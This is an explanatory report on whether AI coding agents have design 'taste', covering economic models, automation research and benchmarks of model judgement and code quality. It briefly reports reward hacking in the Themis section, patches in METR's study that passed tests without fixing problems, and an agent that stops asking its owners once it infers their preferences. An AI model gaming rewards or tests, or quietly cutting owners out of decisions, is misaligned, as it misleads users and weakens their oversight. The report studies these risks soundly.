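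AI's effect on a worker's value therefore depends on which skill distinguished the worker. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study of call-centre staff in which AI made novices 34% more productive and hardly changed the results of experienced staff, whose main advantage had been predicting the best reply. An engineer whose reputation rests on forecasting which designs age badly should expect something similar, while one who is unusually good at working out what the owners care about might gain.

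Their later paper, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025), splits judgement in two. Opportunity judgement is the ability to notice that something could be improved. Payoff judgement is the ability to know what to do in a given situation. In the simplest version of their model, a worker keeps improving a product until she fails to spot another improvement. If she spots one with probability γ each round, and each is worth M after her effort, the whole process is worth

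```
γ·M / (1 − γ)
```

A worker with γ at 0.5 gets M in total and one with γ at 0.9 gets 9M, so a tool that doubles M adds M to the first worker's total and 9M to the second's. Better tools therefore always raise the value of opportunity judgement in this model. An engineer who sees that the shop's forty copies of the tax rate should be one, and then sees what that change makes possible, gains more from a coding agent than a colleague who stops after the first repair does.

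Payoff judgement, which is knowing how to get a lot out of each success, doesn't always become more valuable as tools improve. People with a better tool put in less effort, and may put in so much less that their work succeeds less often than before. The time they save still leaves them better off, but those with better payoff judgement lose more when there are fewer successes.

Surprisingly, the theory predicts that better tools can make full automation less attractive. An automated system uses judgement that somebody fixed in advance, so Agrawal and colleagues assume that it spots at most as many opportunities as a person would. Small shortfalls add up over many rounds. If the person's γ is 0.9 and the machine's is 0.81, the machine's total is about 4.3M, compared with 9M for the person. The machine would have to earn more than twice as much per improvement to catch up.

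Unlike a system with fixed rules, a coding agent reads the code in front of it and can change its plan halfway through. If an agent had a γ of 0.95, its total would be 19M, and the same arithmetic would favour removing the person. The prediction depends on the machine's judgement staying behind while its other abilities improve, and the model includes no reason why it would. The best reply is that people sometimes find out what they want only when they see a design, so nobody could have given the machine their preferences beforehand. This is a stronger reason to keep people for payoff judgement than for opportunity judgement, which is largely a matter of noticing things.

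Machines can also predict preferences. After watching the owners make a hundred similar choices, an agent might infer that they would pay $300 to avoid a bad sale and stop asking. The owners' control would then depend on the agent detecting when they changed their minds, or when they sold the shop to somebody who cared less.

*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) predicts instead that once AI can answer hard questions, the most able people will move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage over AI is largest. In the long run, AI may displace routine workers completely. In software, this would mean that the best designers work on systems unlike anything built before, while agents handle an ordinary shop's databases.

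People who keep part of a job may also do that part better. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* describes a model he built with Goldfarb in which a worker divides a fixed amount of time among essential tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, the worker can give more attention to the rest, which is valuable because one badly done task spoils the whole product. An engineer who used to spend four hours a week on each of ten tasks could spend 40 on design if machines took over the other nine. But if her company then starts ten times as many projects, she is back to four hours on each design. Aghion and Tirole's overloaded superior seems to describe that company better.

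### Bainbridge's ironies

All of these models assume the person's skill is fixed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation erodes that skill. She was writing about industrial plants where computers had taken over much of the process control and operators monitored the computers.

Her argument starts with the designers of such plants, who see the operator as unreliable and automate everything they can. The operator keeps whatever they couldn't work out how to automate, which tends to include the hardest cases. He has to watch for faults and take over when the automatic system fails.

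An operator who takes over from a computer needs skills that fade without use. Physical control gets clumsier, and people recall knowledge more slowly if they seldom need it. They also learn what works by acting and seeing the result, which an operator who only watches doesn't do. When he steps in during an emergency, he first has to find out what state the process is in, which he would already know if he had been running it by hand. Watching is also hard, because people can't stay alert for long when almost nothing happens. If the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, he is in a poor position to check them.

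Bainbridge noticed that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have that experience. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training operators, because they rarely get to practise.

In software, she would predict that engineers get the faults that agents have failed to repair, in code the engineers didn't write. The shop's engineer might go a year without touching the storage code and then have to decide, while customers wait, whether to rebuild it. Lack of practice also changes the result of the forecast formula. If the model's error stays at 0.8 and the correlation at 0.5, but the engineer's error grows from 1 to 1.6, the weight on the engineer's judgement falls from 0.29 to zero, although the model hasn't improved.

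Bainbridge's argument is weaker if the automatic system eventually handles the hard cases too. Suppose agents used to leave 20 serious faults a year and an engineer in good practice repaired 90% of them, so two stayed broken. If better agents leave only two faults and the out-of-practice engineer repairs 40% of them, about one stays broken, which is an improvement despite the engineer's decline. If they leave four, the result is slightly worse than before. Bainbridge's reasoning explains the engineer's decline, but the effect on the software also depends on how fast the agents improve.

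Defenders of Bainbridge can point out that faults differ in size, that the remaining ones may be the most damaging, and that a shop without a competent engineer may not know which faults it has. A more basic difference between plants and software is how much time people have to decide. A plant operator may have minutes, while a team choosing between two database designs often has days to read the code and relearn what it forgot. Bainbridge's account of lost practice therefore applies to software design better than her account of emergencies does.

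### The supply of experts

Bainbridge's remark about later operators concerns people who never acquire the skills in the first place, a problem economists have begun to model. In the lecture slides *LAIbor Economics* (2026), Autor asks whether people can gain judgement "without the sweat equity of grunt work". In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), the economist Enrique Ide builds a model in which beginners pick up skills by working alongside experts. Automating the beginners' tasks raises output immediately, because the experts can get more done on their own. But fewer beginners learn what the experts know, so the next generation is less skilled, and growth can be lower in the long run.

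A simple calculation, separate from Ide's model, shows how long this could go unnoticed. In a hypothetical industry with 100 expert designers, 5% retire each year. The industry hires 20 juniors a year and a quarter become experts, so the number of experts stays at 100. If agents take over the junior work and the industry hires only eight juniors a year, two become experts. The number of experts slowly falls towards 40, but after ten years there are still about 76. Any company can put off the problem for longer by hiring experts from the others, so it has little reason to train its own.

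AI might also teach juniors what they used to learn from routine work. Ide considers one version of this, AI co-pilots that give people access to knowledge that once took experience to acquire. In his model, co-pilots make up for part of the loss by helping workers who never learned the skill, but they can also weaken a junior's incentive to learn it. This may not matter to a company that only needs good designs, as long as the co-pilot's advice is sound, but it would matter a great deal to one that expects its engineers to notice when the advice is wrong.

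## Tests of how well models judge designs

To combine an engineer's forecast with a model's, a team needs to know how often each is wrong. Several research groups have tried to measure this for models, mostly by showing a model two options and asking which is better. Deciding which answer counts as right is the hard part. Researchers have used what happened afterwards, what experts prefer, and what editors or programmers once chose. A model can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

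### Taste-Bench

Taste-Bench is the test closest to software design. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines taste as the ability to make good decisions during a long task, when the results appear only later. The researchers look for decision forks, which are points in an agent's work where it could have gone in two directions and one led to a better result. The model under test reads the task and the agent's work up to that point, then picks a direction without seeing what came next.

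Pan and colleagues found forks in two ways. They compared pairs of attempts at the same task where one succeeded and the other failed, treating the point where the two split as a fork and the successful attempt's direction as the right answer. They also looked within single runs for detours, where an agent took one direction, hit an error, and succeeded after switching to another. The engineering runs were 2,677 attempts by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 agents at tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming problems from real projects. Another 1,132 runs came from AI research tasks.

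A model read all these runs and proposed 4,657 forks, most of which failed its own checks. Four other models then screened the rest. Pan and colleagues threw out a question if all four could answer it from the wording of the two options alone, and kept the others only if all four agreed with the recorded answer after reading the full record. This left 502 questions, 390 of them about engineering.

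One question comes from Ansible, a program for configuring many computers at once. Ansible groups instructions into reusable bundles called roles, and a command called ansible-doc prints their documentation. The agent had to make this command print a standard placeholder when a role's description was missing, without breaking anything that relied on the old behaviour. Inside the program, helper functions collect the information about each role, and other code turns it into the text that users see. The two options were:

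- **A:** add the placeholder while preparing the text for users, and leave the helpers' output alone.
- **B:** make the helpers themselves return the placeholder.

At this point the agent had read the main source files and listed the test files but hadn't run the tests. It chose option B, and three of 28 tests failed because they call the helpers directly and expect the old output. It then switched to option A, and all 28 passed, so A is the right answer. B looks reasonable and perhaps neater, because any code that calls the helpers would get the placeholder automatically. But a careful engineer might have foreseen these failures, since changing what a shared function returns can break any code that uses it.

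This is a very short-term forecast, because the agent could learn the answer as soon as it ran the tests. The question is also which design works, rather than which of two working designs is better. The two versions of the shop's software, with the sales-tax rate in one place or in forty, pass the same tests, so they would never produce a fork. Pan and colleagues give the example of a clean implementation whose benefit appears only when later changes turn out to be easier, but their engineering labels don't measure how easy later changes are.

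Each of the 14 models answered every question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and got credit only if it was right both times, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest at 59.7%, just ahead of GPT-5.5 at 59.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol got 65% of its individual answers right, compared with 50% for guessing.

These scores probably understate how well models choose in ordinary work, because every question comes from a point where at least one agent went wrong, and a model with similar tendencies will tend to repeat the mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol picked the losing direction in both orders on 156 of the 502 questions, more often than random guessing would. The 14 models did worst on engineering detours, where the agent's own first choice had failed. They averaged 35.9% on those, compared with 58.1% on engineering forks between separate attempts.

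Pan and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 estimate how far ahead someone at the fork would need to see before the right answer became clear.

| Where the deciding evidence is | Questions | Mean score of the 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact is already visible | 158 | 62.3% |
| Hints are visible and together settle it | 219 | 42.9% |
| The next thing the agent sees | 56 | 31.5% |
| Later work, such as a completed test | 69 | 21.0% |

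Longer reasoning didn't help. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score by −0.2 percentage points and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's by +2.2, both within the margin of error. Both models wrote their longest reasoning on the questions in the bottom row, where they did worst.

This fits Nedelcu's argument that design judgement is hard for models because feedback is slow. But a quick local check would have settled 56 of the 69 questions in the bottom row, and only 13 needed more work. Taste-Bench therefore contains almost no evidence about choices whose effects take months to appear.

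Pan and colleagues also don't compare the models with people. Two reviewers went through 100 questions, choosing a direction blind and then judging again after they saw what had happened. In the second round, 170 of their 172 clear judgements matched the recorded answers, which is good evidence that the answers are sound. But the paper reports no score for the blind choices. If the reviewers got 80% right, an engineer could still improve on the best model's decisions. If they got 45%, these decisions are hard for everyone, and a company might lose little by leaving them to the model. Using the formula for combining forecasts also requires knowing whether people and models get the same questions wrong, which the blind choices could have shown.

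### How far programmers agree about good code

Preferences need a different kind of test, because no later event can show that a team was wrong to want more comments. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), 73 experts compared 2,944 pairs of short Python programs. The programs in each pair solve the same problem but differ in one respect: how many comments they have, how far they split the work into functions, how readable they are, or how fast their time and memory use grows with input size. Three experts rated each pair on a six-point scale, from strongly preferring one program to strongly preferring the other.

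Two experts rating the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average. If they had picked ratings at random, with all six equally likely, they would have differed by about 1.94. On commenting, their average difference was 1.93, about the same as for random ratings. They agreed most on readability, where they differed by 1.49 on average.

Experts agree so little that no model could match them all, so it is more useful to test whether a model can recognise a given preference in real code. Mokhova and colleagues asked 13 models to choose between two descriptions, such as minimal and extensive commenting, and then between two programs that fitted those descriptions. GPT-5 mini chose the program that matched its stated preference only 25% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27%, while chance would give 50%. Some smaller models seemed much more consistent, but only because they kept choosing the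 option in the same position. Qwen3-8B's two choices matched 90% of the time, but it never chose the same option again when the researchers swapped the order.

The low scores may exaggerate the problem. A programmer can reasonably say she likes few comments and then prefer the heavily commented version of a confusing program. Mokhova and colleagues checked that their experts could tell, for example, which program had more comments, but they didn't test whether the experts' choices matched their stated preferences.

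GPT-5 mini's ratings had a similar overall spread to the experts', but on individual pairs they differed from the experts' mean by an average of 1.85 points. A model like that could give the shop a rough estimate of how many programmers like heavily commented code and still be wrong about whether the payments team does. The team can tell the agent what it wants, but the agent then has to recognise code that fits the instruction, and the tested models did this badly.

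People's preferences also depend on what they can see. In *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025), users asked for programs such as web pages and games, ran two models' answers and voted for the one they preferred. The researchers then had other models predict about 4,700 of these votes, choosing one answer, the other or a tie. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 56.7% of the time from the code alone and 62.3% when it also saw the results of running the code. The best model reached 66.2% with both. These models are now old, but newer ones would also need to see a page to know whether people will like how it looks.

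### Experts against outcomes in research

The closest comparisons between models and experts come from judging research ideas, which is like choosing a software architecture in that the choice is made long before the result is known. In August 2026, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they could predict which of two ideas from published papers had done better in experiments.

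Two other studies compared models' predictions with the judgements of whole fields. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026), models predicted which of four tiers of journal had published an idea. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026), they predicted which of two papers had more citations.

| What counts as right | Models without special training | Model trained on past examples | Human experts |
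|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher's preference | 60% (best model) | – | 77% (estimate) |
| Results of experiments | 51.9% (GPT-4.1, all pairs) | 77% on all pairs, 64.4% on a set of 45 | 48.9% on the same 45 |
| Journal tier, in management | 31.1% (average) | 59.2% | 41.6% |
| Citations | 81.6% (best model) | 82.7% | – |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time on the journal tiers and 50% of the time on the pairs, or less where a model had to give the same answer in both orders.

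People beat the models when the standard was another researcher's preference, but lost to trained models when it was experimental results or journal tiers. The choice of standard probably explains much of the difference. If every researcher wrongly believes that some technique works, a model that correctly disagrees will be marked wrong when the standard is their preference, whereas experimental results can show that all the researchers were wrong. Similarly, ten engineers could all favour separate databases for the shop even if a shared one would have been cheaper to run.

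The 77% also comes from unusually clear cases. Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers, and four of them scored each group of proposals written by Claude. At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only preferences a researcher held with strong confidence, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs.

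The discussions showed why experts disagree. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal. In 23%, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, and in 21% they gave different weights to qualities such as importance and novelty. The last two causes closely match the forecast and preference parts of taste. Experiments could settle many of the factual disputes, but not how much researchers should value novelty.

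The best model on TASTE was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, whereas longer reasoning did not help the models in Taste-Bench. Much of its shortfall came from the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same research question. On these pairs, models gave too much credit to the proposal that answered the question more directly, although the instructions told them not to focus on this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs, according to Baig and colleagues, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 right. With only 92 pairs in total, each model's overall score has a margin of error of about ten points.

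Wen and colleagues' comparison with experts is small too. Their system got 29 of the 45 pairs right, and the majority vote of five experts got 22. Using only the most accurate expert on each topic raised the experts' score to 27. But the experts weren't drawing on a reliable shared judgement. Each agreed with the majority 75% of the time on average, and five people tossing coins would do so 69% of the time, because each person's vote helps make the majority.

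Gong and colleagues' human panel was made up of 48 journal editors and editorial board members. They read only each idea's research question and theoretical framing, whereas journal editors normally have the whole paper. The models were given the same short text, but some had been trained on thousands of examples in that format. This makes it less surprising that a small trained model was better than the panel at predicting what journals like theirs had accepted.

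Journal tiers and citations also measure something different from whether an idea works. Gong and colleagues criticise citations because they build up over years and partly reflect where a paper appeared and who its authors know. Tong and colleagues could reply that their training also helped when they compared papers linked to the same researcher. But a model trained on journal tiers or citations would still learn a field's fashions along with its good judgement. Predicting either is closer to Su's idea of taste, knowing what people will love, than to predicting which design will be easy to change. Models may already be fairly good at predicting what people will love, since GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on citations with no special training, although its original training data may have included some of the papers.

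### How a lab trains a model to score code

Programmers leave a similar record of their judgements whenever they tidy a file and save the new version. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) used such records to train reward models, which read a piece of code and return one number for its quality. A lab can use that number as the reward when it trains a model to write code.

They searched GitHub for saved changes to a single file that seemed to improve one of five things: correctness, speed, memory use, security, or readability and maintainability. Several language models checked that each change had one clear purpose. They labelled the version after the change as the preferred answer and the version before it as the rejected one, and had a model write a request that both could answer. With further pairs from programming contests and from code with deliberately added bugs, they had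 more than 350,000 examples.

During training, the reward model scores both versions. A standard formula turns the gap between the scores into the probability that the newer version is better, and the loss measures how far the model was from the right answer:

```
P = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of newer − score of older))
loss = −log(P)
```

Suppose the newer version repeats the tax rate less often, and the model scores it 2 and the older version 1. Then P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, P would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. After each batch of examples, the training software adjusts the model slightly to reduce the loss, so the model gradually learns to score the programmers' choices higher. Paul and colleagues also add a penalty that keeps the scores from becoming extreme. Most examples come with an instruction that names the quality to judge, so the same model can score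 a program's readability separately from its speed.

Paul and colleagues' largest model chose the preferred version in 87.6% of the readability and maintainability pairs, compared with 75.5% for Athene-RM-70B, one of the strongest earlier reward models. The GitHub changes in the test came from different projects and later years than those in the training data. Nedelcu objects that nobody can define a measure of maintainable code, but Paul and colleagues partly got around this because they needed only examples of such code.

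But their examples show only that a programmer considered a change an improvement and, in the GitHub test pairs, that a project accepted it. Nobody checked whether the new version was easier to change afterwards. The restriction to single files also excludes most architecture. If the shop's forty copies of the tax rate were in forty files, the data would exclude a change that replaced them with a single copy. It would also exclude a move from a shared database to separate ones.

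Using the score as a reward is also harder than predicting past choices. A coding model that tries thousands of variations will find whatever scores well, including features that only happened to accompany quality in the examples. If tidier versions tended to have more comments, the coding model might learn to add unnecessary ones. Researchers call this reward hacking, and 87.6% accuracy on ordinary code doesn't show that a reward model would withstand it.

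### Whether models can learn taste

Pan and colleagues tested whether training improves a model's decisions. They told one copy of Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model, which option had worked out better in each engineering decision, and had it write out reasons for choosing that option. They then trained another copy to produce the same reasoning and choice without being told the answer. On questions from tasks it hadn't trained on, the trained copy scored 47.9%, up from 30.0% before training. That was slightly above the much larger Claude Opus 5, at 46.7%, but below GPT-5.6 Sol, at 56.9%.

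The trained model then advised a coding agent, also built on Qwen3.6-27B, on 41 tasks that were new to the adviser. The agent completed 14.6% of the tasks without advice, 33.7% with the trained model's advice, and 39.0% with correct advice at every fork. The adviser had chosen correctly at 77 of the 98 forks in these tasks.

This is impressive for such a small model, but the adviser relied on earlier attempts at the same tasks, which had already revealed where the important decisions were and what the two options were. On new work, somebody has to notice the decision first, just as the shop's engineer has to find the choice of database inside a pull request called "add payments". The notes also included an instruction to run tests before submitting the work, which may have helped regardless of the advice.

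The studies of research ideas also found that models can learn from records of past results. Training on 6,000 older pairs raised GPT-4.1's accuracy in Wen and colleagues' test from about 52% to 77%. Their system scored 63.6% on 35 unpublished ideas, which it couldn't have seen. Training GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning didn't help, perhaps because a model that can't yet predict the results can't explain them either. Pan and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the answer to the copy of the model that wrote the reasoning.

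What a model learns about one subject can partly carry over to others. When Tong and colleagues trained a model only on computer science papers, its accuracy at predicting citations rose by 6.5 percentage points in physics and 3.4 in mathematics. Training on papers from all fields raised accuracy by 16.8 points in physics and 9.8 in mathematics. A model trained on the designs of online shops might therefore help judge a hospital's software, but it would probably do better if its training included designs from hospitals.

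Models that are better at programming aren't always much better judges. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did little better than chance on TASTE, although both were among the best models at general agent tasks. Across 11 models, scores on Taste-Bench had a correlation of 0.63 with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of finished programming work. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.89. Judgement may therefore improve faster if labs train models for it directly than if they wait for it to improve with general ability.

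The main obstacle to teaching models the forecasting part of taste seems to be a shortage of examples with known results. None of these studies trained a model on how much maintenance designs later needed, which is what the shop's engineer is trying to predict when she chooses a database. Records of old projects could supply such examples, but a lab would have to account for programmers repairing heavily used code more often, even when it is well designed.

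## Measurements of the code that agents write

A model that can pick the better of two designs may still write the worse one on its own. Researchers have tested whether agents' code meets the standard that human taste would set by showing it to maintainers, measuring its structure as it grew, and having other programmers and agents try to change it.

### What maintainers would merge

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real open-source projects. A model solves a problem if its patch (its edits to the code) passes a set of tests. In March 2026, METR published a study in which four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for such problems. They also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged into their main code. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch.

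The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR treats this rate as the most that any author could expect from these reviewers, and divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If 60% of a model's patches pass the tests and the maintainers would merge 25%, the adjustment raises the 25% to 37% and narrows the gap from 35 points to 23. The actual gap averaged 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it.

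The adjustment assumes that reviewers mistakenly reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. It is also based on only 47 reviews, so the true baseline could plausibly be from 55% to 81%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. In the example above, the gap would be 15 points with a baseline of 55% and 29 points with a baseline of 81%, so the gap is real but its size is uncertain.

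The 68% also means that the maintainers disagreed with their own projects' past decisions about 15 times out of 47. Most of these disagreements seem to have been over finishing touches, because the maintainers judged the human patches to be, on average, 90% of the way to something they would merge. Standards may also have changed since the projects accepted the patches, and the maintainers lacked the automated checks they normally see. Even so, the result is consistent with the low agreement among the experts who rated short Python programs.

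METR also counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way there, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met. The models still scored roughly half as high by this standard as they did on the tests, so the maintainers' fussiness doesn't explain the gap.

Some of the rejections had little to do with taste. Maintainers could reject a patch because it failed to fix the problem, broke other code, or was of poor quality, for instance wordy or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without fixing the problem. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in quality.

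Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, dates from 2025, so these acceptance rates describe older models. The agents also had only one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults.

### Newer models and a machine judge

For more recent models, the nearest equivalent is Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, which has 100 tasks from twelve open-source projects. It reports how often a model's solution works, and how often it both works and is "tasteful". A tasteful solution must avoid bloat, follow the project's conventions and compare reasonably well with an expert's solution. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

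| Model | Works | Works and is tasteful | Tasteful share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 30.5% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.6% | 29.5% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.7% | 34.7% | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |

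Both families have roughly doubled their tasteful scores. Much of the increase came from one early jump in the share of working solutions that were tasteful. That share has since stayed between 56% and 69%.

Snorkel AI measures taste by averaging the scores of two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. It set the passing marks by comparing these judges with human reviewers. But the leaderboard has no human entry, and METR's 68% suggests that a second expert's solutions might also fail quite often.

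*Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) compares which tasks were solved by three models that were tied in July. Each model had produced a tasteful solution to 33 of the 95 tasks that counted (34.7%), but all three had done so for only 13 tasks, and at least one had done so for 55. Anyone who could reliably pick the best of the three models' attempts would therefore get 58% of the tasks right. An engineer could use her taste to make that choice even if she writes no code, although another model might learn to do it.

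A task from another benchmark shows what a failure of taste can look like. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, had maintainers write down what they would insist on before merging a change. One task was to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error stream.

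The user sees the same text either way. But if somebody later changes the function to send warnings to a file, the first line of each warning will go to the file and the rest will still go to the screen. The maintainer had made this a reason to refuse the patch. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in June 2026, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks and 51.8% on all 150.

### When agents build on their own code

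In all of these tests, the agent edits a program whose structure people chose. In Orlanski, Roy and colleagues' *SlopCodeBench* (2026), it starts with an empty folder and has to build on its own design decisions. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 stages, called checkpoints. At each one, the agent receives a description of what the program should now do and its own code from the previous checkpoint. It can't see the benchmark's tests or its earlier conversations.

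One problem asks for a tool that searches through code, and it has five checkpoints:

1. Search Python files for an exact piece of text or a simple text pattern.
2. Search JavaScript and C++ files too.
3. Search by the structure of the code, using patterns with blanks that can match any expression.
4. Add rules that select particular parts of the code, and repair matches automatically.
5. Add support for Go, Rust and Java.

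An agent that ties its first version closely to Python has to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth, while one that keeps each language's details in a separate component only has to add a component. Nobody tells the agent at the start that more languages are coming, but the first description contains a hint, because each search rule can include a list of languages even though only Python is allowed. Predicting more languages from that hint is the kind of judgement that programmers call taste. In one solution, one function had grown to 117 lines by the last checkpoint, with branches for every kind of rule.

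Orlanski and colleagues measure this sort of growth with a number they call erosion. It uses cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent routes through a function and is roughly one more than the number of decisions in it. Each function gets a mass, and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions whose complexity is above 10:

```
mass    = complexity × √(lines of code)
erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions
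```

Suppose the shop's checkout program has three small functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines, and a large one with a complexity of 12 and 36 lines. The small ones each have a mass of 4 × 4, or 16, and the large one has a mass of 12 × 6, or 72. Erosion is 72 / 120, or 0.60. An agent now adds payment by instalments, which takes eight more decisions and 28 more lines. If it puts them all in the large function, that function's mass rises to 20 × 8, or 160, and erosion rises to 160 / 208, or 0.77. If it puts them in a separate function instead, with a complexity of 9, erosion falls to about 0.43.

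The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are near copies of other lines or match one of 137 wasteful patterns.

None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of the checkpoints. A model passes a checkpoint only if it passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake can make it fail all the later checkpoints. GPT-5.5 passed the tests of a checkpoint's main functions 66.8% of the time. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%.

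For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python projects on GitHub. The agents' code had an average erosion of 0.68, compared with 0.34 for the human projects, and an average verbosity of 0.44, compared with 0.19. Erosion also rose over time in 53% of the human projects, but more slowly than in the agents' code.

The speeds are hard to compare because a checkpoint adds a whole feature, while the human figures come from saved changes that may be much smaller. The human projects also had reviewers, and no people attempted the 36 problems. Low erosion does not seem to make a project successful. Projects with more than 10,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, had an average erosion of 0.37, slightly worse than the 0.33 for hobby projects.

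Telling the agents to write better code helped at first. One prompt, which warned them against faults such as huge functions, needless checks and deep nesting, cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, which is below the human average, and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But quality generally kept declining at about the same rate as without the prompt, and GPT-5.5 passed 9.2% of checkpoints, down from 14.8%. The engineer at the shop could therefore control a good deal about the code with one paragraph of instructions, but she would have to keep checking whether the agents still followed them.

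Asking agents to tidy the code afterwards may not work either. *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?* (2026) examined 403 pull requests in which agents tried to make code more readable. The changes often made the code more complex and lowered its maintainability scores.

Models released since then have hardly raised the pass rate. GPT-6 Astra has the highest on the leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, at 16.3%. It passes 32 checkpoints, while GPT-5.5 passes 29. Its verbosity is 0.16, slightly better than the human average, but its erosion is 0.56. Claude Opus 5.5 passes 14.3% with an erosion of 0.70, and GPT-6 Sol passes 15.3% with an erosion of 0.79. Some newer models are clearly less wordy, but most still put too much code into a few large functions.

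In SlopCodeBench, erosion had almost no correlation with whether the agent passed the next checkpoint (−0.02) and only a weak one with the next checkpoint's cost (0.17). The number of lines predicted both better. So erosion measures something many programmers dislike, but over at most eight checkpoints it didn't predict the trouble they would expect it to cause. It also can't detect most architectural mistakes, such as using the wrong database for the shop.

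### Code that people write with AI

The results look different when a person stays in charge. In *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), developers produced 76 solutions that added a feature to a Java web application, about half of them with AI assistants. Another 75 developers each received one of these solutions at random and added another feature without AI. If AI had made the code harder to change, the developers who received AI-assisted code should have taken longer.

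They were slightly faster, with a median of 136 minutes compared with 173. But the difference could easily be due to chance, because the margin of error runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 developers for this second stage but had 75, so the study had only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. About half of all participants also took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates.

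The trial is good evidence against a large harm from the AI tools of late 2024, which mostly completed code or answered questions while a developer decided what to keep. It doesn't contradict SlopCodeBench, where agents worked alone and built on their own code several times. The trial randomly assigned code to developers, but the people who had originally written that code chose whether to use AI. Fewer of those who chose AI were advanced Java programmers. If that made their code weaker, the AI may have helped more than the times suggest.

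Results from real projects are less reassuring. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) followed open-source projects after they adopted Cursor, an editor with a built-in AI assistant. Borg and colleagues describe it as a study of 806 projects that compared changes in the adopters with changes in other projects over the same period. The adopters produced code much faster, but an automated checker found more problems in it. New warnings about complexity rose from 7.6 to 22.9 per project per month, and 16 of the 20 kinds of warning became more common.

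Part of this increase is due to volume, since a team that writes twice as much code of the same quality will get about twice as many warnings. The warning counts are per month rather than per line, so a higher count doesn't mean that each line got worse. But a team with more complicated code to maintain still has more work to do, unless agents maintain it too.

### Whether agents need readable code

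Many rules of good style exist because people have limited memory and patience. A programmer loses track halfway through a 2,000-line function, but an agent can read all of it in seconds. If agents maintain the code, some of what engineers call good taste might stop being useful.

In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) took six programs and used agents to make a second version of each, which behaved the same but was either messier or cleaner. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version. It succeeded equally often on both, but on the cleaner version it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process and companies pay for) and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

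These savings are modest, and both researchers work for SonarSource, whose product SonarQube they used to define clean code. The experiment suggests that untidy code makes agents slightly less efficient. It can't show whether they can cope with a badly chosen database, because it deliberately kept the architecture the same in both versions.

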